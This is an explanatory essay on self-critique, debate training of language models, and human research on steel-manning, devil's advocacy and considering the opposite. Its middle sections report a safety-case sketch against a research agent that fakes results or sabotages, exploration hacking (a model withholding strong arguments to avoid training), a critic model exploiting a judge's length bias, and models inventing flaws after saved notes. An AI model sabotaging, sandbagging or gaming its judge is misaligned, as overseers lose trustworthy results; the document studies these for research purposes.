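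After this training, an eight-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies got 88.9 per cent of its facts right, up from 65.3 per cent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 per cent but needed 5.7 times as many checks. *RLAC* also reports that trained critics worked better than fixed ones. This training depends on a reliable way to check whatever the critic names. It would work for a claim that two school studies use the same data, but not for a claim that a review has given too much weight to weak evidence.

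Another result from Google DeepMind suggests that the judge can be a bottleneck even when the critic can tell whether an answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

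### What a safety case would need

Higher accuracy on contest problems isn't enough to show that a model is safe to use. A developer who wants to show this can write a safety case, which sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe for one particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI research agent that could sabotage the company using it, for example by faking results. Their argument makes four claims:

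1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best play, so neither could gain much by changing strategy.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

It is hard to tell whether debaters are playing close to their best. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training and found that both had stopped clearly improving by about 40 per cent of the way through. But a model might stop improving because it never tries certain strong arguments, so training can't reinforce them. If the model avoids those arguments in order to prevent that reinforcement, researchers call it exploration hacking. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence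 she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't know of a robust way to rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap in their argument.

Even the best play leads to correct answers only if obfuscated arguments don't win and the judge is reliable enough. Random mistakes by the judge should average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias, as Bob did with the judge's preference for length. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that debaters trained under that protocol fell into degenerate strategies, but the debaters were one-billion-parameter models, so the result is weak evidence about more capable ones.

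Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training while the agent works, to keep its error rate low. To limit the harm from remaining errors, they would run the agent in an isolated data centre for perhaps twelve hours, extract a research paper, have a trained checker debate the paper repeatedly, and reset everything. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and one in a thousand is bad, it will take one bad action per run on average. Sabotage that needs ten bad actions is then unlikely, unless the errors cluster or the agent can coordinate across runs. The argument doesn't cover settings where a single error could be disastrous.

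Google DeepMind's results cover only a small part of this. After debate training, the model still got about a quarter of new problems wrong. Much of this error probably reflects limited ability, since a model trained with the answer key still got 23 per cent wrong. But in the safety case, every wrong answer counts as an error, whatever its cause. Buhl and colleagues themselves say the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

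### What a reward adds to an instruction

Bob's prompts provide the clearest evidence that rewards can shape behavior in ways instructions can't. One prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only flaws that mattered. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, looking for flaws and quibbling when he found none. Once right answers earned more reward than wrong ones, Alice also stopped following the instruction to give wrong answers.

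A model instructed to raise a serious objection loses nothing by giving a weak one. Opposed rewards penalize the critic for weak objections and the author for flaws it missed. This works only as well as the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones, which is why the same incentive produced useful criticism in some runs and bluffing in others.

Alice and Bob were the same model, with one set of weights, but they had different prompts, read different text and were rewarded for different things. Sharing weights saves memory, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other, and both roles may miss the same errors. Asking a model to attack its own answer also uses one set of weights for both sides, but without a reward that depends on whether the attack succeeds.

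## What steel-manning is, and what arguing the other side does for people

Philosophers have long advised people to look for flaws in their own opinions, though people are rarely rewarded for finding them. Psychologists have tested this advice since the 1980s by asking people to argue against their own views or by giving them an opponent.

### Steel-manning and similar practices

Steel-manning a position, or an objection to one's own, means working out the best case for it and responding to that case, even if nobody has made it. Other ways of dealing with an opposing view have different aims. Suppose a parent at a school meeting says that children on a four-day week will forget everything over the weekend.

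| Practice | What a listener does with the remark | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of charity | Treats "everything" as an exaggeration and takes the parent to mean that children will remember less | The parent did mean that |
| Refutation | Presents evidence that children remember as much as before | The evidence shows that the claim is false |
| Devil's advocacy | Argues the parent's side because the chair asked for a critic | The meeting examines the plan more carefully |
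| Ideological Turing test | Explains the worry as parents who share it would | Those parents recognise it as their view |
| Steel-manning | Adds that children who are already behind may lose the most, which an average score could hide | There is no better case for the worry |

In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named after the test of whether a machine can pass for a human, people who hold a view judge whether someone else has stated it properly. Nobody can certify a steel man in the same way, so a writer who stops at a mediocre objection may never learn that there was a better one.

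People often mix these practices up. In Heterodox Academy's classroom exercise *All Minus One*, students try to produce a "steel man" that classmates who hold the view can confirm is correct, but this is actually an ideological Turing test. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, wants to drop the word "charity". Some people use the word to mean finding out what a person believes, others to mean improving on that belief, and others to mean being friendly.

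"Strongest" is also ambiguous, because the most persuasive objection, the one opponents care about most and the one most likely to be true can all be different. The most persuasive objection to the review's conclusion that the four-day week doesn't lower test scores may be that children lose a fifth of their teaching. It is simple and alarming, but a school that replaces five six-hour days with four days of seven and a half hours still teaches for thirty hours. Parents who oppose the change may mostly worry about who will look after their children on Fridays, which has nothing to do with test scores. The objection most likely to be true is that seven of the studies use data from the same state, but it is duller than the point about lost teaching, and no parent has raised it.

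A request for "the strongest counterargument" leaves whoever answers it to choose which kind of objection to give. A campaigner needs the most persuasive one, while a head teacher who has to keep working with the parents needs to understand the one they hold. Someone checking the review needs an objection that is probably true and would also change the conclusion. Some of the twenty studies almost certainly had small samples, for example, but this may make little difference to the result.

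### Improving someone else's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that someone who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that. That person has to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from teachers who agree with him and supply the rebuttals. If an important truth has no opponents, Mill says, we must imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find.

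In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett adapts rules for criticism that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that this person wishes they had put it that way. The critic should then list the points on which the two agree, especially any that few people share, and mention anything learned from the other person. The critic may begin criticizing only after taking these steps.

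Dennett's first rule, like steel-manning, asks the critic to improve on the original argument, but the person who made the argument can reject the new version. This stops the critic from quietly replacing the argument with a different one. A person writing objections to her own conclusion has no such check, because nobody is there to tell her she has missed the point.

In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey examine what goes wrong when an improved argument is no longer the opponent's, which they call an "iron man." They also see good reasons for improving arguments, since the truth is more likely to come out against a capable opponent, and anyone who can't find one may have to construct one. Improving an argument can also help people whose interests rarely get a hearing, and it can teach. In one of their examples, a class discusses John Rawls's theory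 of justice, which asks us to imagine choosing fair rules for society without knowing anything about ourselves. A student says nobody could do that, and the professor restates this as an objection that our relationships make us who we are. The student probably didn't mean that, but he learns what a better version of his point looks like.

Their example of a harmful improvement comes from American politics. In a television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly pointed out that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower overall by the end of Reagan's time in office. That claim is easier to defend, but it isn't what Cantor said, and it misrepresented Stahl's argument by making her look as if she had her facts wrong.

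Aikin and Casey therefore advise against improving an argument if doing so makes its earlier critics look as if they attacked a straw man. They also advise against it when the argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when the work would crowd out more important matters, and when improving it would encourage the speaker to make more bad arguments.

#### Is steel-manning niche or normal?

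Bensinger and Zack M. Davis disagree about how often people should steel-man. Bensinger considers it useful for thinking of new ideas but wrong as a standard way to conduct an argument. He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes that question harder to answer. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who finds it unsatisfying when people respond to steel-manned versions of his arguments, because these rarely resemble what he thinks. Bensinger would rather people try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests and look for facts that would change somebody's mind. He thinks people who want to discuss a better argument that occurred to them during the conversation should say that they are changing the subject.

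Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's beliefs. He couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he needs to. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass for him before pointing out his mistakes. If someone makes a flawed criticism, he can learn by fixing the flaw and checking whether the new version works, but he would learn nothing by rebutting the original. Programmers do this all the time when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own corrections.

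A commenter on Bensinger's post gives an example of what can happen without steel-manning. He spent more than an hour arguing with a religious person that free will is compatible with a predictable world. In the end, the religious person said that this had to be right in some sense, because God knows the future, and that the real objection was to his wording.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Davis concedes that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and that the ideological Turing test is the remedy when this happens. A commenter on his post proposes steel-manning positions and using the ideological Turing test for people. By that rule, someone who wants to know whether the school review is right should steel-man the objections to it. But Bensinger's concern still applies, because critics' actual reasons may include facts that nobody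 else would think of. A teacher who distrusts the studies might know that her state made its tests easier in the year the schools switched.

### Considering the opposite

In one of the best-known experiments on self-opposition, participants had to do much less than build a steel man. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty new evidence about it. People tend to find faults in studies that contradict their views and overlook similar faults in studies that support them. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

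This question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. A second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result. The researchers in that experiment used reading materials to draw people's attention to the opposite possibility.

The question works well as a check on evidence because it gives the reader a specific comparison to make. A reader of the school review might accept a study that compared scores before and after the switch and found no loss. She can ask whether she would have accepted the same study if it had found a loss. If she would have objected that the schools were already changing, that objection is just as strong against the finding of no loss.

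But considering the opposite can reduce bias without making people more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two possible reasons why it changes judgments. People may choose a point between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain and move toward the middle. Either change would help someone whose first opinion was too extreme, but would mislead someone whose extreme opinion was right.

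Later results are also mixed. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, in which a starting figure pulls later judgments towards it. After a high starting figure, people put their likelihood of using a supplier again at 73.5 per cent. Considering the opposite lowered this to 68.2 per cent, but made no measurable difference to their ratings of the supplier's service.

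### Guessing twice

Averaging several people's numerical guesses usually improves accuracy because some are too high and others too low. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked whether one person could get some of this benefit by assuming their first guess was wrong and making a second.

Let e₁ be the error of the first guess and e₂ the error of the second, with overestimates positive and underestimates negative. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. If the first guess is too high, averaging improves on it whenever

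−3e₁ < e₂ < e₁

Suppose an event happened in 1700 and someone first guesses 1750. Any second guess between 1550 and 1750 makes the average of the two more accurate than the first guess. A much worse guess can still help if it is wrong in the other direction. For example, 1560 is off by 140 years, but it brings the average to 1655, which is off by 45 years instead of 50.

Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half simply guessed again. The others had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses reduced the typical error by 0.3 per cent in the first group and 4.1 per cent in the second.

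White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the special instructions. Students who simply guessed again repeated their first date 20 per cent of the time, whereas those who had to assume they were wrong almost never did. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median, or middle value. Suppose a student repeats 8 of the 40 dates, improves on 18 and does worse on 14. Her median improvement is zero, although she improved more often than she got worse. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

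In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig accept that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. They argue that reluctance to change an answer is a real feature of how people think, so a measure can legitimately reflect it. That is reasonable, but getting people to change more answers helps only if the extra changes are improvements, and White and Antonakis's measure shows no extra improvement.

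#### Which way was the mistake?

One part of the instructions, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, can make their answers less accurate. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine experiments with 8,465 people, most of them about quantities such as the percentage of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Participants who had to answer this question before guessing again were more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme in the same direction, so that someone who had guessed 30 per cent might go down to 20. This helped when the right answer was extreme, but most right answers weren't, and for those the question reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it.

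People may have no idea whether their first guess was too high or too low, since it was their best one. In a simple model, Gaertig and Simmons calculate that if the second guess is a fresh draw from the same range as the first, and that range centres on the truth, the average of the two beats the first guess about 64 per cent of the time. If people instead start from their first guess and move in a random direction, the average beats it 44 per cent of the time, so they would do better to keep their first guess.

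Another technique is to guess the way someone you often disagree with would. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* tested this in five experiments with 6,425 people and reported that it helped. Other researchers reanalysed the data in a way that allowed for more variation and found no gain. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reconciles these results. In its three further experiments, with 2,884 people, the technique made answers to difficult questions more accurate and answers to easier ones less accurate.

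This is probably because, under the formula, the range of helpful second guesses is four times as wide as the first error. If the first guess is off by 50 years, the range covers 200 years, but if it is off by 5, the range covers only 20, and a second guess far from the first will probably miss it. Telling people to disagree with themselves therefore does the most harm when their first answer was good.

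### Writing both sides and meeting the other side

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical Thinking*, Julia Zavala and Deanna Kuhn gave 60 undergraduates information about a city's problems and two candidates for mayor. Some wrote an imaginary conversation between two television commentators discussing the candidates, while others wrote an essay on the merits of each. All then wrote a short television advertisement for their preferred candidate.

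Of the students who had written a conversation, 20 per cent made at least one unsupported claim in the advertisement, compared with 60 per cent of those who had written an essay. The conversation group also compared the candidates more often and criticised their proposals more. A person working alone can therefore produce a fuller argument in less than an hour by writing for two voices. The experiment doesn't show that the students chose a better mayor, and an advertisement can support every claim with evidence and still leave out whatever counts against its candidate.

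Kuhn also helped test Mill's idea that a real opponent matters. Iordanou and Kuhn (2020), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, had 131 pupils aged 10 and 11 discuss whether their country should generate electricity from gas or solar power. Over eight sessions, pairs of pupils exchanged messages with other pairs. Some classes wrote only to pupils who disagreed with them, and others only to pupils on their own side. All the pupils eventually saw the same 24 pieces of information, and even those who never wrote to an opponent planned how to answer one.

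In their final essays, 16 pupils who had argued with opponents mentioned a weakness of their own side or a strength of the other, compared with four who had talked only to allies. They usually went on to answer the point. The two groups were about equally likely to attack the other side, at 62 and 63 per cent. So arguing with opponents seemed to make pupils more willing to admit what counted against their side, and it didn't make them more combative.

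Many of the other differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to each kind of discussion, so a difference between the classes may explain some of the result. Pupils who met opponents also heard different conversations from those who didn't. To test whether sincerity itself matters, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same.

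### Appointed critics and sincere ones

The Catholic Church began using a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to make the case against her. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so he was arguing his own view.

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks this difference matters. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001. In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount and saw scripted messages that seemed to come from the others. In some groups, one of these others argued for a high amount. The arguments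 were the same whether participants believed that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original position, even though the technique is meant to make people question it.

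The second experiment used a management problem and compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first believed what she was arguing and that the second disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third believed. None of the three led to more or better solutions. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, even compared with the devil's advocate who believed her argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role, because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

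Neither experiment had a right answer, so the results show that sincere dissent made people think more widely, but not whether it helped them decide correctly. Nemeth also compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Not every group has a sincere critic, and a devil's advocate is better than no critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, come to a similar conclusion about groups. They add that dialectical inquiry, in which the critic proposes an alternative plan as well, also works better than expert advice given without any conflict.

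A later experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, used a task in which each team member knows only some of the facts, and the best option becomes clear only when the members share them. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. A team that agrees too easily should probably appoint a critic, but if a member already disagrees, the team should listen to that person first.

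When a language model writes an objection because the prompt requires one, the objection is more like a devil's advocate's than one from someone who actually disagrees. Readers who know this may discount the objection even when it is good, or become more confident in their own view because they have answered it.

### Why people reason better with others

A theory from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would explain much of this. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011) they argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. Someone making an argument can start with whatever supports her side and leave the listener to object. The listener risks being misled, so he should be more demanding. The theory predicts that people will judge their own arguments leniently and other people's more strictly.

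Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own explanations as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the explanation, and they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong. The researchers had also led them to believe they had chosen a different answer, so the explanation seemed both to come from someone else and to contradict them. It is hard to tell which made them stricter.

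Groups can do much better than individuals at some problems. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 75 per cent of groups solved a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 9 per cent of individuals. But one member can demonstrate the puzzle's answer to the rest, and many disputes have no such answer. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people who already agree can talk each other into more extreme views, and they expect reasoning to work best among people who disagree but share an interest in the truth.

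The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, because people might also favour their own side out of attachment to their beliefs. The experiments by Lord and colleagues and by Zavala and Kuhn also count against a strong version of the theory, because people working alone did look at the other side when given the right question or writing task. Their one-sidedness seems to be a habit that a good procedure can weaken.

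No procedure can supply knowledge that a person doesn't have, and people who try to disagree with themselves still tend to be wrong in the same direction. Herzog and Hertwig also averaged each student's first guess with that of another student chosen at random. This reduced the typical error by 7.1 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for averaging it with the student's own second guess, made after assuming the first was wrong. The uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero, but another result also suggests that a second person helps more. Two students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date 17.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for one student's two guesses when the student was told to assume the first was wrong, and 7.9 per cent without that instruction.

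A reader of the school review can question herself and discover that she would have rejected some of the studies if they had reported a loss. But she can't raise a change to one state's tests as an objection if she has never heard of it. A teacher from that state could tell her about it, and wouldn't let her dismiss it as easily as she might dismiss an objection of her own.

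## How well language models write and recognise strong objections

A language model's training data covers far more subjects than any one person has read about, so it may well include the fact that a state changed its tests. The model may still leave the change out of its objections, or list it fifth of five without identifying it as the most important. Writing an objection and rating one are separate skills, and a model needs both to challenge its own answer. A model that rates objections badly may keep a wrong answer despite having written a good objection to it, or abandon a right answer because of a bad objection.

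### How much of a position an objection refutes

Experts who disagree about whether a moral theory is right can often agree that a particular argument against it fails. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this to study questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for finding one. They collected positions in philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety, along with objections to them, and rated each objection by hand. Three of their scales, each running from 0 to 1, matter most here:

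- **Centrality** is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the objection refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the share of the objection's own statements that are true.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the objection refutes. To see why, suppose a reader fully believes a position and the claim it rests on. An objection of strength s lowers her confidence in that claim from 1 to 1 − s. If the claim is false, her confidence in the position should be 1 − c, where c is the claim's centrality. Averaging over the two possibilities, her new confidence in the position is

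(1 − s) × 1 + s × (1 − c) = 1 − sc

When the position is an argument for a conclusion, the product measures how much support the argument loses. The invented ratings below are for four objections to the review that found no harm to test scores from a four-day school week.

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Product | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies use one state's data, and its schools were already improving | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1 |
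| Some studies had small samples | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Children lose a fifth of their teaching, so their scores must fall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has shown that the children will earn as much as adults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the review had raised a reader's confidence in its conclusion from 50 to 80 per cent. The first objection removes 30 per cent of that gain, which lowers her confidence to 71 per cent. The third would severely undermine the conclusion if it were true, but it is false because these schools have lengthened their days to keep the same teaching hours. The fourth is true, but the review made no claim about earnings. Three of the four objections are true, so a model that checked only for truth would have no reason to prefer the first to the other two true ones.

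Centrality and strength are hard to separate in practice. One objection in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, still forces them to think strategically. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each rater's two scores gives similar results, 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products when they score models on these two scales.

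Each objection also gets an overall rating, which starts from the product and goes up for insight or down for errors, vagueness and padding. Appeals to authority and bare complaints that the position's claims lack justification add nothing to strength.

#### Do the experts agree?

Four to six people independently rated 52 of the objections, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained. Most of the large disagreements had come from reading the position or the objection differently. The raters sometimes agreed closely on an objection's strength while holding opposite views about its conclusion, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than the questions they address.

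But the raters were a small group of colleagues, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every objection in the dataset. People with other philosophical instincts might agree with one another just as closely on different ratings. In one case, raters still disagreed after discussion about how convincing a thought experiment was. The question in it was whether someone born without legs is any freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs at birth.

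### How closely models match the experts

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rated it at 0.9 and called it an excellent critique. Another objection correctly locates the "ought" in the second premise, since Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs can't all be true unless people ought to do what she thinks they ought to. The experts gave this objection full marks for strength.

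The two objections open with the same sentence and make the same kind of accusation, so a reader has to work through the argument to tell which is right. Cooper and colleagues say the mistake was typical of models at the time, which often reached a verdict without much thought. In 2025, switching on a model's private reasoning made little difference. The researchers suspected that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to this task.

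Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 objections to 560 positions. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model would score 100 if its ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the experts', and 0 if they were unrelated. The researchers estimate that even an ideal rater would score only about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy.

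The best models were still well below that level in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the researchers' wider index, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Ratings of objections make up 60 per cent of the index, and the rest comes from a test of decision theory and a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. Full marks on both tests would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on rating objections ((73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56). Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect the best models to start approaching the ceiling for rating objections around mid-2027.

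A model's ratings of objections can correlate highly with experts' ratings and still be too high. If the experts rate three objections at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and a model rates them at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect. Yet in a self-challenge, the model would treat a feeble objection as a significant problem and a significant problem as a near-refutation. A model can choose the best of several objections if it ranks them correctly, but to decide whether to change its answer, it also needs to rate their strength accurately.

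#### Teaching a model to rate objections

Weaker models can learn a good deal from the experts' ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate each objection with a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The training rewarded near matches to the expert's rating as well as exact ones, since the expert might easily have chosen a neighbouring number.

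The researchers measured how often the model ranked two objections to the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. A mistake counts for only 0.02 if the expert rated the objections 0.45 and 0.43, but for 0.8 if the ratings were 0.9 and 0.1. They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and training reduced the error in all five. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one split, longer training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053, although the model learned from only 262 objections.

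Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections, especially those written by models. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written objections at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of them, and to 10 per cent of 42 equally weak objections written by people. After training, it gave no objection in either group a score that high.

The comparison doesn't establish that a fluent, confident style leads language models to overrate other models' objections, since some of the model-written objections were in the dataset because earlier model judges had overrated them. The trained model didn't simply learn to mark down a certain style, because it remained better than the original when the researchers rewrote the objections in other words. It could still have been relying on cues that survive rewriting.

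The obvious next step is to use the trained judge as a source of reward when training models to write objections. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, as it has been with other model judges.

A judge of this kind also learns mainly whether an objection would matter if its facts were right, and much less whether they are right. Cooper and colleagues told raters to check factual claims only where that was easy, and otherwise to use their best guess. This makes sense for philosophy. For the school review, though, an objection that seven studies share one state's data is very valuable, but only if it is true, and someone has to check the papers to find that out, however good the judge is at weighing arguments.

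### Writing objections

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws that they would otherwise have missed. But the measurements also suggested a gap between what models can recognise and what they write, with even large models leaving relevant knowledge out of their critiques.

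OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in computer programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that evaluators preferred its critiques of naturally occurring mistakes to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time, and that it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

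A reader can run a program to see whether it fails, but objections to arguments are harder to test. With the dataset, one model can write a new objection to a position and a second model can rate it, after seeing how the experts rated several existing objections to the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, but so far their index covers only how well models judge objections, not how well they write them.

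The 2025 version of the dataset included 478 model-written objections, about half the total, and they were disproportionately weak. This is poor evidence about a typical objection from a current model, because the models were older and the researchers deliberately picked many objections that were difficult to judge. The dataset is more useful for seeing how objections go wrong.

#### Objections that fit anything

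A generic objection could be used unchanged in an essay on another subject. Under the dataset's rubric, a remark that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" is dead weight unless the critic names the complexities and explains why they matter. Complaints about small samples and unknown long-term effects are only slightly more specific.

Sometimes a model makes a good point and then gives an example that gets the point wrong. The raters disagreed about how much credit such objections deserve. Experts can ignore the bad example and work out the rest of the argument themselves, so they may find a model's objections more useful than non-experts do, even though non-experts need them most.

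Asking the model to play an expert critic probably won't help much by itself. Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, cite a study that gave models 162 personas and found no improvement in accuracy on factual questions. They recommend telling the model what to look for and what standard to apply, though they didn't measure whether this produces better objections. For the school review, that could mean asking which finding would most change the conclusion if it were wrong, and which passage in the studies gives reason to doubt it.

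#### Flaws that aren't there

A model that expects its user to want criticism may find fault with sound work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. In one experiment, the user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as failing an exam after being told his work was fine, and was frustrated that he had not been corrected. The model could save a note, and it then evaluated 40 sound arguments in a new conversation with the note loaded.

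Without a note, none of the five Claude models claimed to find flaws in more than 4 per cent of the arguments. With a note, the rate rose to 46 per cent for Opus 4.8, 54 per cent for Fable 5, 60 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 65 per cent for Sonnet 5. Nobody had asked for harsh criticism of these arguments. In 92 per cent of the notes, the model had turned one complaint into an explicit standing instruction about how to evaluate the user's work.

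Another model decided whether each piece of feedback asserted a flaw, so some of those figures could reflect that model's mistakes. But the models also graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, where the researchers could compare the grades directly with reference grades. When given a note of this kind, all five models graded fully correct proofs too low.

When a user asked for kindness after a painful event, the models made the opposite error and missed more flaws. Sonnet 4.6 missed the mistake in 29 per cent of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22 per cent, and Fable 5 missed 24 per cent of the fallacies in flawed arguments, up from 19 per cent. Both kinds of note therefore affected the models' verdicts on the work as well as their tone.

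False alarms at these rates make criticism hard to use. Suppose a critic reviews 100 arguments, 80 of them sound, and objects to all 20 flawed ones. If it also objects to 1 per cent of the sound ones, nearly all its objections are justified, but if it objects to 60 per cent of them, only 20 of its 68 objections are. The experiment tested saved notes, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a direct request such as "be brutal", but it gives a reason to tell the model that finding no serious flaw is an acceptable result.

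#### Repairs that nobody mentions

Steel-manning can also hide a flaw. In an example from Loweimi and colleagues, a company asks a model to review a $5 million expansion plan by first presenting the strongest version of it. The model might invent a hiring schedule that isn't in the plan, then conclude that the staffing risk is under control. The company would then approve a plan that nobody had proposed. This is the "iron man" that Aikin and Casey warned about, and the reader may also not notice the substitution.

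A model asked for the best case for the school review could make the same mistake by assuming that all seven studies had adjusted for the earlier improvement. It could also strengthen an objection to the review with a fact it has no evidence for. Loweimi and colleagues suggest asking for the strongest version that the text itself supports, with any repairs listed separately to show where the original has gaps. This is a precaution against a mistake that models might make, and they don't report how often models make it.

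### What developers ask for

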